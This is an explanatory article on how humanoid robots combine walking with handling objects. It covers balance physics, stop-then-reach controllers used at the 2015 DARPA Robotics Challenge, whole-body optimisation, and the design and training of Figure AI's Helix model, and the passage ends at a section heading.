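# How Figure AI's Helix 02 combines walking and handling objects

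## Why walking and handling objects interfere with each other

When a humanoid robot carries a bowl across a kitchen, the bowl shifts the robot's weight forward, and each footstep jolts the hand that should keep the bowl level. Figure AI released Helix 02, the control model for its Figure 03 humanoid, on 27 January 2026, as Ngo (2026) reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. Helix 02 is a stack of neural networks that turns sensor readings into movement. It controls the legs, torso, arms and fingers together, using camera images and short instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter".

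Roboticists use the term loco-manipulation for moving through a space and handling objects as one continuous activity. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the difficulty: "Lift something and your balance changes; step forward and your reach changes." Figure gives no numbers for either effect, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the launch included no error rates or count of attempts. Textbook mechanics can give a first approximation of the size of these effects, and measurements on other humanoids supply some of the rest.

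### Basic terms

A policy is a trained neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next command. For a walking robot much of the input is proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint positions and body motion. In the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hold My Beer*, built for the small Unitree G1 humanoid, this means the last five readings of 27 joint positions and 27 joint speeds, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and the commands already sent. Out come 27 joint targets. A joint target is the position that a joint should reach next, and a simple motor loop, such as the one that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use in *FALCON*, turns it into a torque:

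torque = k₁ × (target − position) − k₂ × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper. A spring has to stretch before it can hold a weight, so an arm carrying an object hangs slightly below its target unless another part of the controller compensates.

None of those signals is visual. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a worded instruction and outputs robot movements. In *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the VLA's large network outputs arm positions and a walking command about ten times a second, and a separate leg policy, running 50 times a second, carries out the walking command. Jiang, Chen and colleagues note that most earlier VLAs dealt only with the upper body. Helix 02 is a VLA for the whole body, with a faster network underneath for balance.

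Engineers train such policies in two main ways. One starts from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely to record examples for the network to copy. In Jiang and colleagues' work, an operator moved the robot's arms through a virtual-reality headset, steered its legs with a joystick, and went through each of three tasks 50 times. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. This happens mostly in simulation, where a fall does no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once.

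A simulated robot never matches the real one exactly, so engineers usually use domain randomisation. They vary masses, friction, delays and similar properties during training so that the policy also works on hardware that differs from every simulated version. Jiang and colleagues scaled the mass of each body part between 80 and 120 percent, varied the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 3.0, delayed commands by two to eight time steps and shoved the robot every four seconds. Figure reports using "extensive domain randomization" for the balance network in Helix 02 but does not give the ranges.

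The older way to combine walking with handling objects is a state machine, which needs no learning. It is a hand-written program that switches between separate behaviours when set conditions are met, for instance from walking to stopping to grasping once the counter is near enough.

### What a load does to balance

The centre of mass is the average position of the mass of the robot and whatever it carries. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) calculates it by multiplying each part's position by its mass, adding the results, and dividing by the total mass. The support polygon is the area on the floor enclosed by the robot's points of contact. It covers both soles and the floor between them when both feet are down, and shrinks to a single sole when the robot lifts a foot. A robot standing still on level ground, touching nothing else, stays up only if its centre of mass is above the support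 polygon.

Take a 60 kg robot, close to the 61 kg that Figure lists for Figure 03, and let it hold a 5 kg stack of dishes half a metre in front of its own centre of mass. The combined centre moves forward by

5 × 0.5 / 65 = 0.038 m,

or about 3.8 cm. Figure's specifications do not include the length of the foot. If it is 25 cm, about that of an adult, and the centre of mass starts above the middle, there are 12.5 cm between it and the toes, and the dishes use up nearly a third of them. A load of 20 kg, the robot's rated payload, would at the same distance move the centre by 20 × 0.5 / 80 = 12.5 cm, which is all of it. Hence the habit, in people and robots alike, of holding a heavy box against the chest. Sideways there is less room. A sole 10 cm wide leaves 5 cm on either side, so a robot on one leg with the 5 kg held out to the side has little more than a centimetre left.

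When a robot is moving, the quantity to watch is the pressure point, which is the average position of the feet's contacts with the floor, weighted by the upward force at each. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* (Wieber, Tedrake and Kuindersma, 2016) shows that the pressure point can never leave the support polygon, because feet can push on the floor but not pull on it. On flat ground, the pressure point is the same as the zero-moment point, the point about which the ground forces have no tendency to tip the robot over.

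A short argument connects this point to the robot's motion. Suppose the centre of mass stays at a constant height h and the body does not begin to rotate. The total force from the ground acts at the pressure point p, and its line must pass through the centre of mass x, since otherwise it would set the body spinning. The vertical part of the force equals the robot's weight, mg. The slope of the line then fixes the horizontal part at mg(x − p)/h, and dividing by the mass gives

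acceleration = (g/h)(x − p).

This is the equation of an upside-down pendulum that pivots on the pressure point. The centre of mass always accelerates away from that point, and accelerates faster the further away it is, which is why Wieber and colleagues call the dynamics intrinsically unstable. The time scale of this motion is √(h/g), about 0.3 seconds for a centre of mass 0.9 m up. If the robot takes the 5 kg in its hands without moving the pressure point, the gap between x and p grows from 3.8 cm to about 10 cm in half a second, roughly the time of one step.

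The same equation gives the distance needed between the pressure point and the centre of mass when the robot speeds up or slows down. To accelerate a centre of mass 0.9 m high at 1 m/s², a gentle start for a person, the gap x − p has to be 0.9 × 1 / 9.81, about 9 cm. The pressure point must be that far behind the centre of mass when the robot speeds up, and that far in front when it brakes. This alone takes up nearly three quarters of the half-foot. When the robot brakes with the dishes in its hands, the load has already moved the centre of mass 3.8 cm towards the toes, and braking requires the pressure point to be another 9.2 cm forward. The foot is long enough for either shift alone, but together they come to 13 cm, just beyond the end of the foot.

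A robot can avoid this by braking more gently, drawing the dishes in, leaning back before it slows down, or putting a foot out in front, which lengthens the support polygon. Drawing in the dishes uses the arms, while the other three use the legs and torso, and the best choice depends on what the rest of the body is doing. The robot should also leave a safety margin. Lecture slides from the University of Bonn recommend keeping the zero-moment point away from the edge of the polygon, though they add that the centre of mass itself may pass outside it during movement. This happens regularly in ordinary walking.

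The pendulum is a rough guide, especially when the robot is using its arms. Song, Peng and Kim (2026), in *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass*, argue that tests based on the centre of mass or the zero-moment point are neither necessary nor sufficient to tell whether a robot will fall in general tasks. Engineers developed these tests for regular walking with little upper-body movement, but lifting is irregular and moves the upper body. Song and colleagues instead use the full equations of the robot and the object to compute every combination of centre-of-mass position and velocity from which the robot could keep its current footing.

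They found that a load can improve the robot's ability to balance, up to a certain "critical mass". Extra mass in the hands gives the robot more momentum to balance with, as a pole does for a tightrope walker. Above the critical mass, the limits of the feet and motors outweigh this benefit. The critical mass depends on the robot's posture, stance and joint strength. The 3.8 cm therefore measures how much the legs have to take into account, not simply how much stability the robot loses.

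Releasing an object also disturbs the robot's balance, because the mass of the whole system changes suddenly. Lifting an object and releasing it was one of the two tasks that Song and colleagues ran on their robot. In the kitchen example, the combined centre of mass jumps back by 3.8 cm when the dishes touch the shelf, and the robot no longer needs to lean back as it did to carry them.

### What a step does to the hand

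The reverse effect is a matter of geometry. An arm sets the position of the hand relative to the torso, and the legs decide where the torso is and which way it faces. In symbols,

hand position in the room = b + R r,

where r is the hand's position as measured from the torso, b is the position of the torso and R its orientation. Arm joints control only r. With every step b changes, and R changes too, since the hips sway and the trunk pitches and turns. An arm that holds exactly the same posture before and after a step therefore puts the hand in a different place.

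Small errors in the body's angle can make the hand miss an object. If the robot stops in front of a counter with its heading 5 degrees off, a hand 0.6 m away ends up 0.6 × sin 5°, about 5 cm, to one side, which is enough to miss the handle of a mug. A forward lean of 5 degrees lowers the hand by the same amount and, if the shoulders are half a metre above the hips, also moves it about 4 cm forward. The arm's joint sensors cannot detect either error, because they give the same readings whether or not the body is misaligned. Sensors in the body can detect a lean from the direction of gravity, but a wrong heading relative to the counter shows up only in the camera images.

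Existing leg controllers make errors of about this size. Jiang and colleagues had a simulated humanoid walk forwards or backwards at 0.3 m/s for five seconds, told it to stop, and compared where it settled with where it should have been. A common type of controller, which takes a desired speed as its command, was off by an average of 0.24 m and 0.12 radians (about 7 degrees, which shifts the hand by about 7 cm). Their own controller, designed for clean starts and stops, reduced the heading error to 0.05 radians but the position error only to 0.21 m. The leg policies in this test had no vision, whereas a complete robot could look at the table and shuffle closer.

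The real robot often failed to get into the right position to reach things. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts for each of four ways of approaching an object. In three of them (walking forward, sidestepping and turning), the legs caused most failures. Typically, the robot stopped slightly too short, too far or at the wrong angle, which left the object or the basket out of reach. Stumbles and hard collisions were much rarer.

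As a robot walks between stops, its hands shake. Li and colleagues measured the hand acceleration of a Unitree G1 stepping on the spot under its factory controller. It averaged around 5 m/s², more than ten times the human level. A steady sideways acceleration of that size would tilt the surface of a liquid by 27 degrees. The real motion alternates and is partly vertical, so the angle is only an indication of scale, but a bowl filled to the brim would probably spill.

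An arm can cancel part of this motion. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot whose arm policy had learned to place the hand relative to the torso, so leg movements carried the hand along. The researchers added a third policy that adjusts the arm command to keep the hand at a constant height and tilt in the room. They left its horizontal position and heading free. If they had fixed those too, the robot could hardly have walked, because its body would have had to stay within an arm's length of one spot.

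### What the cameras see and what the hands feel

The head camera moves with the body, so when the robot turns by 5 degrees, a mug 2 m away shifts sideways by about 17 cm relative to the direction of view, even though nobody has touched it. A subtler problem arises when the robot's own arm is in view. The gap between hand and counter can shrink in the image because the arm reaches out or because the robot walks forward, and these two cases require different commands.

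Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks to infer actions from video. When a person or robot works in one place, the camera barely moves and nearly all the change in the footage comes from the arms. When the person or robot walks, the whole scene moves, and a network trained on stationary footage may mistake camera motion for arm motion. So they trained two separate networks. With both, their system averaged 78 percent success across three tasks, compared with 66 percent with one shared network. They consider this difference secondary to the benefit of learning from video.

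Pushing or pulling on an object that does not move with the robot makes the arms and legs depend on each other more than carrying a load does. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes a robot that presses down a lever handle, pulls the door inward while keeping its balance, and repositions its body as the door swings. Adding a term for the hand to the pendulum model gives a rough estimate of the effect on balance. A horizontal force F at height z moves the required pressure point by F × z / (m × g).

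Zhang and colleagues list the forces their robots dealt with in real tasks: up to 20 newtons for carried loads, up to 40 for opening doors and up to 100 for pulling carts. For the 60 kg robot, a 40 newton pull on a handle 1 m above the floor moves the pressure point about 7 cm towards the door. A 100 newton pull at the same height moves it 17 cm, well past the toes. The robot can manage such a pull only if it first leans away or sets one foot ahead of the other. When a door's latch gives and the resistance drops, the lean tips the robot backwards. A door's handle also moves along an arc, so the hand has to follow it and the robot soon has to step while the force is still acting.

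Posture can also help a robot move objects. According to Figure, the robot in the bedroom demonstration pushes an office chair under a desk using forces from its foot placement and body posture as well as its arms. A robot can also brace one hand on a worktop, which then acts as a third foot at a different height. The simple model no longer applies in that case. Wieber and colleagues point out that with contacts on more than one plane there is no single pressure point, so the full equations for all the forces are needed.

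### Two good controllers on one body

Humanoids are less stable than four-legged robots because they have a smaller area of support and a higher centre of mass. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* that this is why early systems dealt with locomotion and manipulation separately. In most walking studies, the upper body stayed upright and researchers could focus on controlling the legs. In most table-top studies, the legs stood still and any force on the upper body was treated as a disturbance they had to absorb. Both simplifications are sound in their original settings. But a walking controller tested with inactive arms and an arm controller tested on a standing robot can each pass every test without being tested while the robot walks and uses its arms at the same time.

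The result depends a good deal on speed. If the robot slowly extends the 5 kg to a point half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward 3.8 cm, and the leg controller shifts the whole body back by that amount to restore balance. The hand is now 3.8 cm short of its goal, so the arm controller extends the arm further. This moves the centre of mass forward again, but only by 5 × 3.8 / 65, or 0.3 cm. The next correction is a fraction of a millimetre, and the body comes to rest about 4.2 cm behind where it began, with the hand on target. Given enough time, two controllers that share no information can reach a stable position, which is a fair argument for the robots that stand still before they reach.

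A fast reach does not leave the legs enough time to react. Suppose the arm moves the load 30 cm forward in about half a second, speeding up and then slowing down at 4 m/s², at a height of 1.2 m. The pressure point has to be about 3.8 cm behind the combined centre of mass to start the load moving and 3.8 cm in front of it to stop the load, while the centre of mass itself moves forward. The legs have to shift the pressure point during the reach. A leg controller without advance information about the reach can react only after the body has begun to tip, and the pendulum error can more than double in the half second that the reach takes. The controller's late correction then moves the shoulders just when the arm has to place the hand accurately, and the arm disturbs the legs again when it compensates.

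The legs and arms also correct errors at different speeds. Li and colleagues describe the legs as slow because they can redirect the body only through separate footfalls, and the arms as fast because their motors can apply a correction at any moment. Their aims also conflict, since keeping a hand steady requires a base that hardly moves, and walking moves the base.

Training the legs with disturbances helps, but the choice of disturbance matters a lot. Researchers often model the upper body as random noise. Jiang and colleagues object that the forces from grasping, lifting and pushing have a structure that noise lacks. They replayed recorded arm movements during training so that the legs would learn to compensate for realistic forces. This makes the leg controller more tolerant of arm movements in general, but it still has no information about which movement is coming.

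The obvious alternative, a single network that controls the whole body, has its own difficulties. Zhang and colleagues observe that a single policy has to learn two loosely related skills at once in a very large space of possible movements, and that one half of the body often comes to dominate the other. *FORGE* (2026) similarly reports that a network free to move the whole body may give up some of its footing to reduce an error at the hand. The researchers first trained a walking policy with the arms still and froze it. They then trained a second policy that commands the arms and may also make small corrections to the legs. They add the two policies' outputs together before they reach the motors, so that changes of stance and of arm posture "remain coupled rather than handled by independent controllers".

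## Robots that stop walking before they use their arms

Making the robot stand still is the simplest way to give separate leg and arm controllers time to adjust to each other's corrections. To fetch a bowl, the robot walks to a planned spot, stops, waits for its body to settle and locates the bowl again. It then plans an arm motion, grasps the bowl, checks the grasp, tucks its arms in and walks away. After each step, a state machine runs a test and starts the next step only if the test succeeds.

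Engineers still use this method, though Figure associates it with "traditional robotics". According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on household robots, many systems that accept free-form instructions finish navigating before they move the arm.

### What the robot tests at each step

A robot that stops walking before it uses its arms must first choose where to stand. *Affordance-Guided Coarse-to-Fine Exploration for Base Placement in Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation* (2025) defines the best spot as the one, at least 0.4 m from any obstacle, where the arm task is most likely to succeed. The task succeeds only if some set of joint angles puts the gripper on the object, the arm can get there without hitting anything, and the action has the expected physical result. A simple state machine typically checks only whether the robot is within a few centimetres and degrees of its planned position and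 heading, so the robot can pass the check and still be unable to do the task. In the experiments of *EgoHumanoid* (2026), a humanoid walked one to five metres before each task and stopped in a slightly different place each time. From some of those places, it could not do the manipulation that came next.

A learned policy controlling the arm can fail even when the object is within reach. *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) cites earlier work in which such policies failed when the robot stood outside the range of positions in their training data. Warehouses can reduce the problem with markers. Digit, the two-legged robot that Agility Robotics sells for moving totes, uses both QR codes and vision to position itself precisely, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

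After the last step the body still sways. A suitable test for stillness uses the capture point, the place where the pressure under the feet would have to be for the body to come to rest. In the pendulum model of the previous section it is

capture point = x + v √(h/g),

where v is the speed of the centre of mass. For a centre of mass 0.9 m up, a forward drift of 0.1 m/s puts the capture point 3 cm ahead of it. The robot can wait until this point stays near the middle of its feet. If the tolerance is too tight, however, it may wait for ever. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes a walking controller that paused whenever it could not shift weight between the feet within safe limits, and sometimes never resumed. Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded, ten ended in falls and four ended with the robot unable to walk on.

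The robot then has to find the object again, because its position relative to the object has changed. *Synergizing Efficiency and Reliability for Continuous Mobile Manipulation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern software for estimating an object's position and orientation needs a steady view for long enough to refine its estimate. Many robots stop completely for this reason alone. The view gets worse again when the hand arrives. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation on the humanoids of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), describes how the hand covers part of the object and shifts the estimated centre away from its true position. Calvert's remedy is to freeze the estimate just before the grasp, so the robot will reach for the old position if somebody moves the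 object after that.

If an object is just out of reach, the problem appears during arm planning, when the planner finds no joint angles that bring the hand to it. The state machine can then order a step forward or a move to another standing spot, but only if a programmer has written that branch.

A robot's arm can complete its planned motion even if the hand slips off the door handle. In 2024 Calvert's group therefore gave Nadia, an IHMC humanoid, three tests for pulling a door open. The grasp had missed if the hand ended too far from its target on the handle, the latch had held if the handle hardly moved after the pull, and the hand had slipped if it had separated from the handle. After any of these failures, the robot went back to the start of its approach. In one demonstration a person disturbed the opening five times, and the robot retried each time until it got through the door.

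Before it sets off, the robot should bring its arms in and return to a posture in which it can walk. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) describes how the team's robot fell at a 2013 competition after its operators forgot to make it stand up before walking. The robot had squatted to turn a valve, which took its knees to their torque limits, and one knee gave way.

The walking controller also has to adjust to whatever the robot is carrying. In *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026), a humanoid carries boxes through a replica of a factory. Its leg policy receives no commands from the arm side, so it has to infer the load from the body's sensors. Any unplanned force on the body poses a similar problem. In July 2024, Nadia went through two doors in 48 seconds but fell repeatedly at the third. Holding its arms out in front to clear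 the frame left its hips barely strong enough to lift a leg, and stiff hydraulic hoses were also pulling on it.

### Atlas at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best documented humanoids that stopped walking before using their arms competed in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, in June 2015. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave each team an hour to complete eight tasks modelled on disaster response: driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, a surprise task, crossing rough ground or debris, and climbing stairs. Calvert estimates that a person could complete all eight in under five minutes. Several teams ran their own software on the same robot, Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

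In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe the Atlas robot used by a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University. It took one 40 cm step every four seconds (0.1 m/s), which let the operators pause it at any point. The same controller could walk reliably at 0.4 m/s. When the robot used its arms, the controller always assumed that both feet were on the ground.

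To turn the valve, the operators sent the robot to the area and drew a line across the valve in a camera image. Software then found the valve's exact outline, and the robot put its fingers inside the wheel and turned it. The door task had four stages: find the door, walk to it, open it and walk through. The robot went through sideways because it swayed so much, and it succeeded in four of five attempts, counting rehearsals. In the failed attempt, its head guard caught on the door frame. The walking controller measured an unexpected sideways force, kept both feet down and stopped, and the operators freed the robot under manual control.

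The most serious incident happened while the robot was standing still. As it began to cut the wall on the second day, its right forearm failed, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software monitored a version of the capture point that also included estimated outside forces. When this point left a safe region between the feet, the software cancelled all arm motions and froze the robot's pose, leaving only the balance controller running. The operators then recovered the robot. The team scored 14 of 16 points over two days without a fall, losing both points on the drill task.

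The IHMC team took more risks with its Atlas. On the first day, the robot fell twice and scored seven points. *IHMC's Running Man runs the DARPA gauntlet* (Vinson, 2015) gives the time as 56:04. On the second day, the team deliberately went slower, completed all eight tasks in 50:26, and came second overall. The Worcester and Carnegie Mellon team had finished its first run about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

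Both of IHMC's falls happened while the robot was walking, so stopping for arm work could not have prevented them. The robot fell on the cinder blocks because it took a large step down without the posture settings for such steps. When it fell on the stairs, the team was rushing, the code had a bug, and the robot was swaying, possibly from damage in the first fall.

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports from the finals and found no fall or error that they could attribute to fast movement. Each of the top six teams had made a major operator error. Going slowly seems to have helped the operators more than it helped the robots keep their balance.

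### A robot that checks its standing spot in 2026

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that still separates travel from arm work, tested in simulation and on a real two-armed mobile robot. A planning model chooses the next subtask, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) carries it out. The VLA succeeded at 80 percent of single tasks in a simulated kitchen benchmark. On 20 longer tasks that required moving between workspaces, the whole system succeeded in only 19 of 100 attempts.

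The researchers traced each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot did not recover from. Local arm work accounted for 53 percent, navigation and standing position for 26 percent, and planning for 21 percent. In many of the navigation failures the robot had reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where the next action was difficult or impossible.

They then added a check between travel and arm work. The robot finds the target in its camera image, calculates the target's distance from depth measurements, and classifies its own position as reachable, marginal or out of reach. From a marginal position, it shifts its base slightly without turning. If the target is out of reach, the robot picks a new spot and plans a path there, keeping an extra 10 cm from obstacles. The distance limits come from successful training runs. The check is still crude because it covers only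 distance, not joint limits or collisions. A separate correction then lines up the gripper with the object.

With these additions and better planning and memory, success in the simulated kitchen rose from 19 to 47 percent. On the real robot, it rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 13 of 20. The real-robot sample is small, and neither result separates the effect of the standing check from that of the other changes.

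Wang and colleagues interpret the drop from 80 to 19 percent as a sign of weakness in the whole chain of execution, not in arm skill alone. Much of the drop could also come from the chance of failure compounding across subtasks. The long tasks have between two and 15 subtasks, and a task with seven independent steps, each 80 percent reliable, would succeed only 0.8⁷ = 21 percent of the time. Calvert makes the same calculation for a building search with seven main behaviours and finds that even at 90 percent each, the full run would succeed less than half the time. A check between stages helps because it can catch a bad position before it causes the next step to fail.

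### What a stop costs and what it gains

Suppose a robot makes 20 transfers and loses three seconds at each stop while it brakes, settles, looks again and sets off. One stop per transfer adds a minute to the job. If the robot has to stop both to pick up the object and to put it down, that adds two minutes. If each transfer would otherwise take 15 seconds, the two stops lengthen the job from five minutes to seven, or by 40 percent.

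The time lost by stopping matters more as robots get faster. The 2015 Atlas walked at 0.1 m/s, so a three-metre walk took 30 seconds and a three-second stop added 10 percent. At 0.4 m/s, the same walk takes 7.5 seconds and the same stop adds 40 percent.

Stopping can still save time if it prevents failures. If clearing up a failed grasp takes 30 seconds, a three-second stop saves time on average when it lowers the chance of failure by more than ten percentage points (3/30). If the likely failure is a smashed plate or a fall, a much smaller reduction is enough to justify stopping.

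Part of that improvement comes from accuracy. A robot that walks at 0.4 m/s and acts on an image 0.1 seconds old has moved 4 cm since the camera took it, and any error in correcting for this movement becomes an error in the hand's position. Standing still removes both this error and the shaking from footsteps.

Separate stages are also easier to test and repair. Engineers can run the grasp a hundred times from one standing spot. When a long task fails, they can usually tell where. Three reviewers independently sorted 30 of Wang and colleagues' failed runs by type of failure, and all three agreed on 26. But good results on separate stages are weak evidence that the transitions between them will work, as the drop from 80 to 19 percent shows.

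Safety is the strongest reason for stopping near people or expensive equipment. A robot with both feet planted can cancel its arm motion and hold its pose, as the Atlas did with the jammed drill. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* describes a similar safeguard at IHMC that beeped when the capture point was about 2 cm off and stopped the arms at 4 cm. A robot in the middle of a step may have to keep moving to stay up. One of Valkyrie's falls happened when its walking motion was cut short after it hit a bumper. Even a standing humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting its power with an ordinary emergency stop does not make it safe. Agility Robotics is leading work on an industrial safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

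A robot can get some of the benefits of stopping while it keeps moving. Wu and colleagues built a planner for an arm on a mobile base. The planner allows enough time for the camera to see each object and keeps the arm away from the limits of its reach, so that it has room for corrections. Near the object, the controller switches from following the planned path to correcting errors at the hand. The robot completed successive tasks faster and more reliably with this system than with the methods they compared it with. They did not test a humanoid, which would also have to manage its footsteps.

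### Whole-body control before Helix 02

Figure summarizes the older approach as "walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again", with separate controllers for walking and handling objects. The sequence fits the robots above well, but the description of the controllers leaves out another method. More than a decade before Helix 02, engineers were already using one calculation to set the motion of the arms and legs together.

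Model-based whole-body control starts from the robot's equations of motion:

M a + h = Sᵀ τ + Jᵀ f.

Here a contains the accelerations of all the joints and of the body as a whole, M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, and h covers gravity and the effects of speed. On the right, τ is the motor torques and f is the contact forces, and S and J specify where on the body these act. The six rows that describe how the body moves and turns in the room contain no motor torques, because no motor connects the robot to the room. Only gravity and other outside forces, mainly at the feet, can change the body's overall motion, so a change in the arms' acceleration generally requires a change in the forces at the feet.

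Many combinations of a, τ and f satisfy the equation. The controller picks the one that comes closest to the accelerations requested for the hands, feet and centre of mass, by minimising a weighted sum of the squared errors. Planted feet must stay still, contact forces must push rather than pull and stay within friction limits, and motors must not exceed their maximum torque. If engineers approximate the friction limits with flat surfaces, all these constraints are linear. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve afresh in every control cycle.

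In the fast reach from the previous section, the arm accelerated a 5 kg load at 4 m/s². That takes a horizontal force of 20 newtons, which the feet have to supply if the rest of the body stays still. A whole-body controller solves for the arm torques and foot forces together, so the legs can respond before the body begins to tip.

The Worcester and Carnegie Mellon Atlas and the IHMC Atlas both used controllers of this kind. The first had separate planners for walking and for arm work, but both planners sent commands to a full-body controller based on quadratic programming. Figure is therefore right that walking and arm work were divided at the upper level, but the lower level already coordinated the whole body.

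People still had to supply much of what the calculation needed. Its model of the load had to be roughly right, since leaving out 5 kg means about 49 newtons of force that the model doesn't account for. The Worcester and Carnegie Mellon team estimated such errors while the robot was operating and treated them as an outside force. People also had to describe the objects. At IHMC between 2016 and 2019, programmers wrote the positions of hands and footsteps relative to each object into the code as fixed numbers, so every adjustment meant changing the code.

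The controller also needed a contact schedule, which lists which parts of the body touch what and when. It could calculate the force at a planted foot but did not plan new contacts, such as a hand on the wall. To get the robot out of the car, the Worcester and Carnegie Mellon team manually divided the motion into phases with different contacts. Each change of contact altered the structure of the optimisation and could make the commands jump, so the team blended the old and new constraints over a short period. This difficulty helps explain why no robot at the finals held the stair rail or steadied itself on a door frame.

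The task logic was hand-written too. Most teams had a single plan for each task, and small differences could disrupt it. One team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The optimisation covered only the present instant. A higher-level planner covered a longer period, but it used a simplified model that left out problems such as an ankle reaching its limit on a step down.

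A robot does not have to stop walking before it uses its arms. Wu and colleagues cite planners from 2018 onwards that keep a mobile base moving while its arm works. In the years after the 2015 finals, IHMC's state machines could run several actions in parallel. Hand-written behaviour can also be fast. In the late 2010s, Calvert's group needed several minutes to get an Atlas through a pull door, partly because the hardware was slow and its laser scanner took time to collect data. In 2024, Nadia performed a pull-door behaviour in 19 seconds. For comparison, Calvert cites a learned humanoid policy from 2025 that averaged 15.4 seconds on other doors, with an 83 percent success rate.

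From March to October 2025, Calvert's group also tried learned control, using VLAs for parts of tasks such as opening a door. The group could not reproduce the published results and went back to hand-written behaviours. Calvert concluded that VLAs still took expertise to get working, though he acknowledges that a bug in his group's software may have caused the failure.

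## The original Helix: a learned upper body on separately controlled legs

In 2025, while Calvert's group was trying learned control and giving it up, Figure was building its robots around it. Figure's *Helix*, published in February of that year, describes a vision-language-action model for the upper body of Figure 02, the company's second-generation humanoid. The model commands 35 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) in the wrists, fingers, torso and head, but none in the legs. Over the following months, Figure added a learned walking policy and then had Helix send walking commands, but a separate controller still moved the legs.

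### Two networks at different speeds

Helix combines a large vision-language model with a small control policy. Large vision-language models recognise many objects and understand free-form instructions, but they are too slow to control a robot's hand. Small control policies are fast enough but usually handle only what they were trained on.

Figure built the slow layer, System 2 (S2), from an open-weight vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet data. S2 receives a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a natural-language instruction. It condenses these into one latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes the goal, seven to nine times a second.

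The fast layer, System 1 (S1), is a transformer with 80 million parameters, making it nearly 90 times smaller than the slow layer. It receives the same kinds of image and position data as the slow layer, but more often, along with the latest latent vector. It outputs wrist positions and orientations, finger movements, and target orientations for the torso and head. It issues these commands 200 times a second, so it uses each latent vector for 22 to 29 commands in a row.

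Each network runs on its own graphics processor inside the robot. S2 writes each new latent vector to shared memory when it finishes computing it, and S1 reads the latest one available, so S1 can control the hands without waiting for the large model.

S1 sends commands at 200 Hz, but it may take in new images less often. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, published a week after the launch, explains that S1 outputs "chunks", short series of commands computed together. If a package slips just after S1 has computed a chunk, the correction may have to wait for the next one. Figure does not say how long a chunk is, so the original Helix's reaction time is unknown.

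### Training on 500 hours of demonstrations

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation by several operators on several robots. The company estimates that this was less than 5 percent the size of earlier VLA datasets. To label the recordings afterwards, Figure cut the video from the robots' cameras into clips and used a vision-language model to generate the instruction that would have led to the action in each clip. The operators didn't have to annotate their own work, but any mistake by the labelling model became a wrong instruction in the training data.

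The training itself used a regression loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the operator's recorded command. Figure does not specify the formula. A common choice is the squared error,

loss = average of (predicted command − recorded command)².

Figure trained both networks together. The error in S1's output adjusts the weights of S1 and, through the latent vector, those of S2. Nobody had to define what the numbers in the vector mean, because S2 learns to produce whatever values reduce S1's error. As a result, an engineer can't tell what goal the robot is pursuing just by reading the vector.

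A known weakness of squared error is that the prediction that minimises it is the average of the recorded commands, and the average of two good movements can be a bad one. If half the operators reached around a jar on the left and half on the right, the average movement hits the jar. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REFINE-DP*, attribute the lower success of one of their own humanoid planners to this kind of averaging. Figure reduced the variety in its recorded movements, at least for its package-sorting work, by getting teleoperators to agree on uniform strategies. Figure says this helped results "significantly" but does not mention averaging as the reason.

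By the time S2 has processed an image, the scene has changed. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s, for example, travels about 6 cm in an eighth of a second. If both networks were trained on images from the same instant, S1 would learn to rely on a latent vector that matches its current image exactly, which never happens on the robot. Figure therefore trained S2 on inputs older than S1's, offset by the delay it expected on the robot.

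Besides the outputs that move the robot, the network produces a "percentage task completion", its estimate of how far the current task has progressed. When the estimate nears 100, the robot can go on to the next behaviour. Figure does not describe how it set the target values for training. The simplest way would be to raise the number steadily from 0 to 100 over each demonstration.

Helix thus replaces the hand-written tests of a state machine with one learned number. This saves a lot of programming, but the number may be less reliable than a direct test, because a failed grasp can look much like a successful one from the head camera. A person or a program also has to supply the next instruction, and Figure does not explain which did so in its demonstrations.

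### Which results came with numbers

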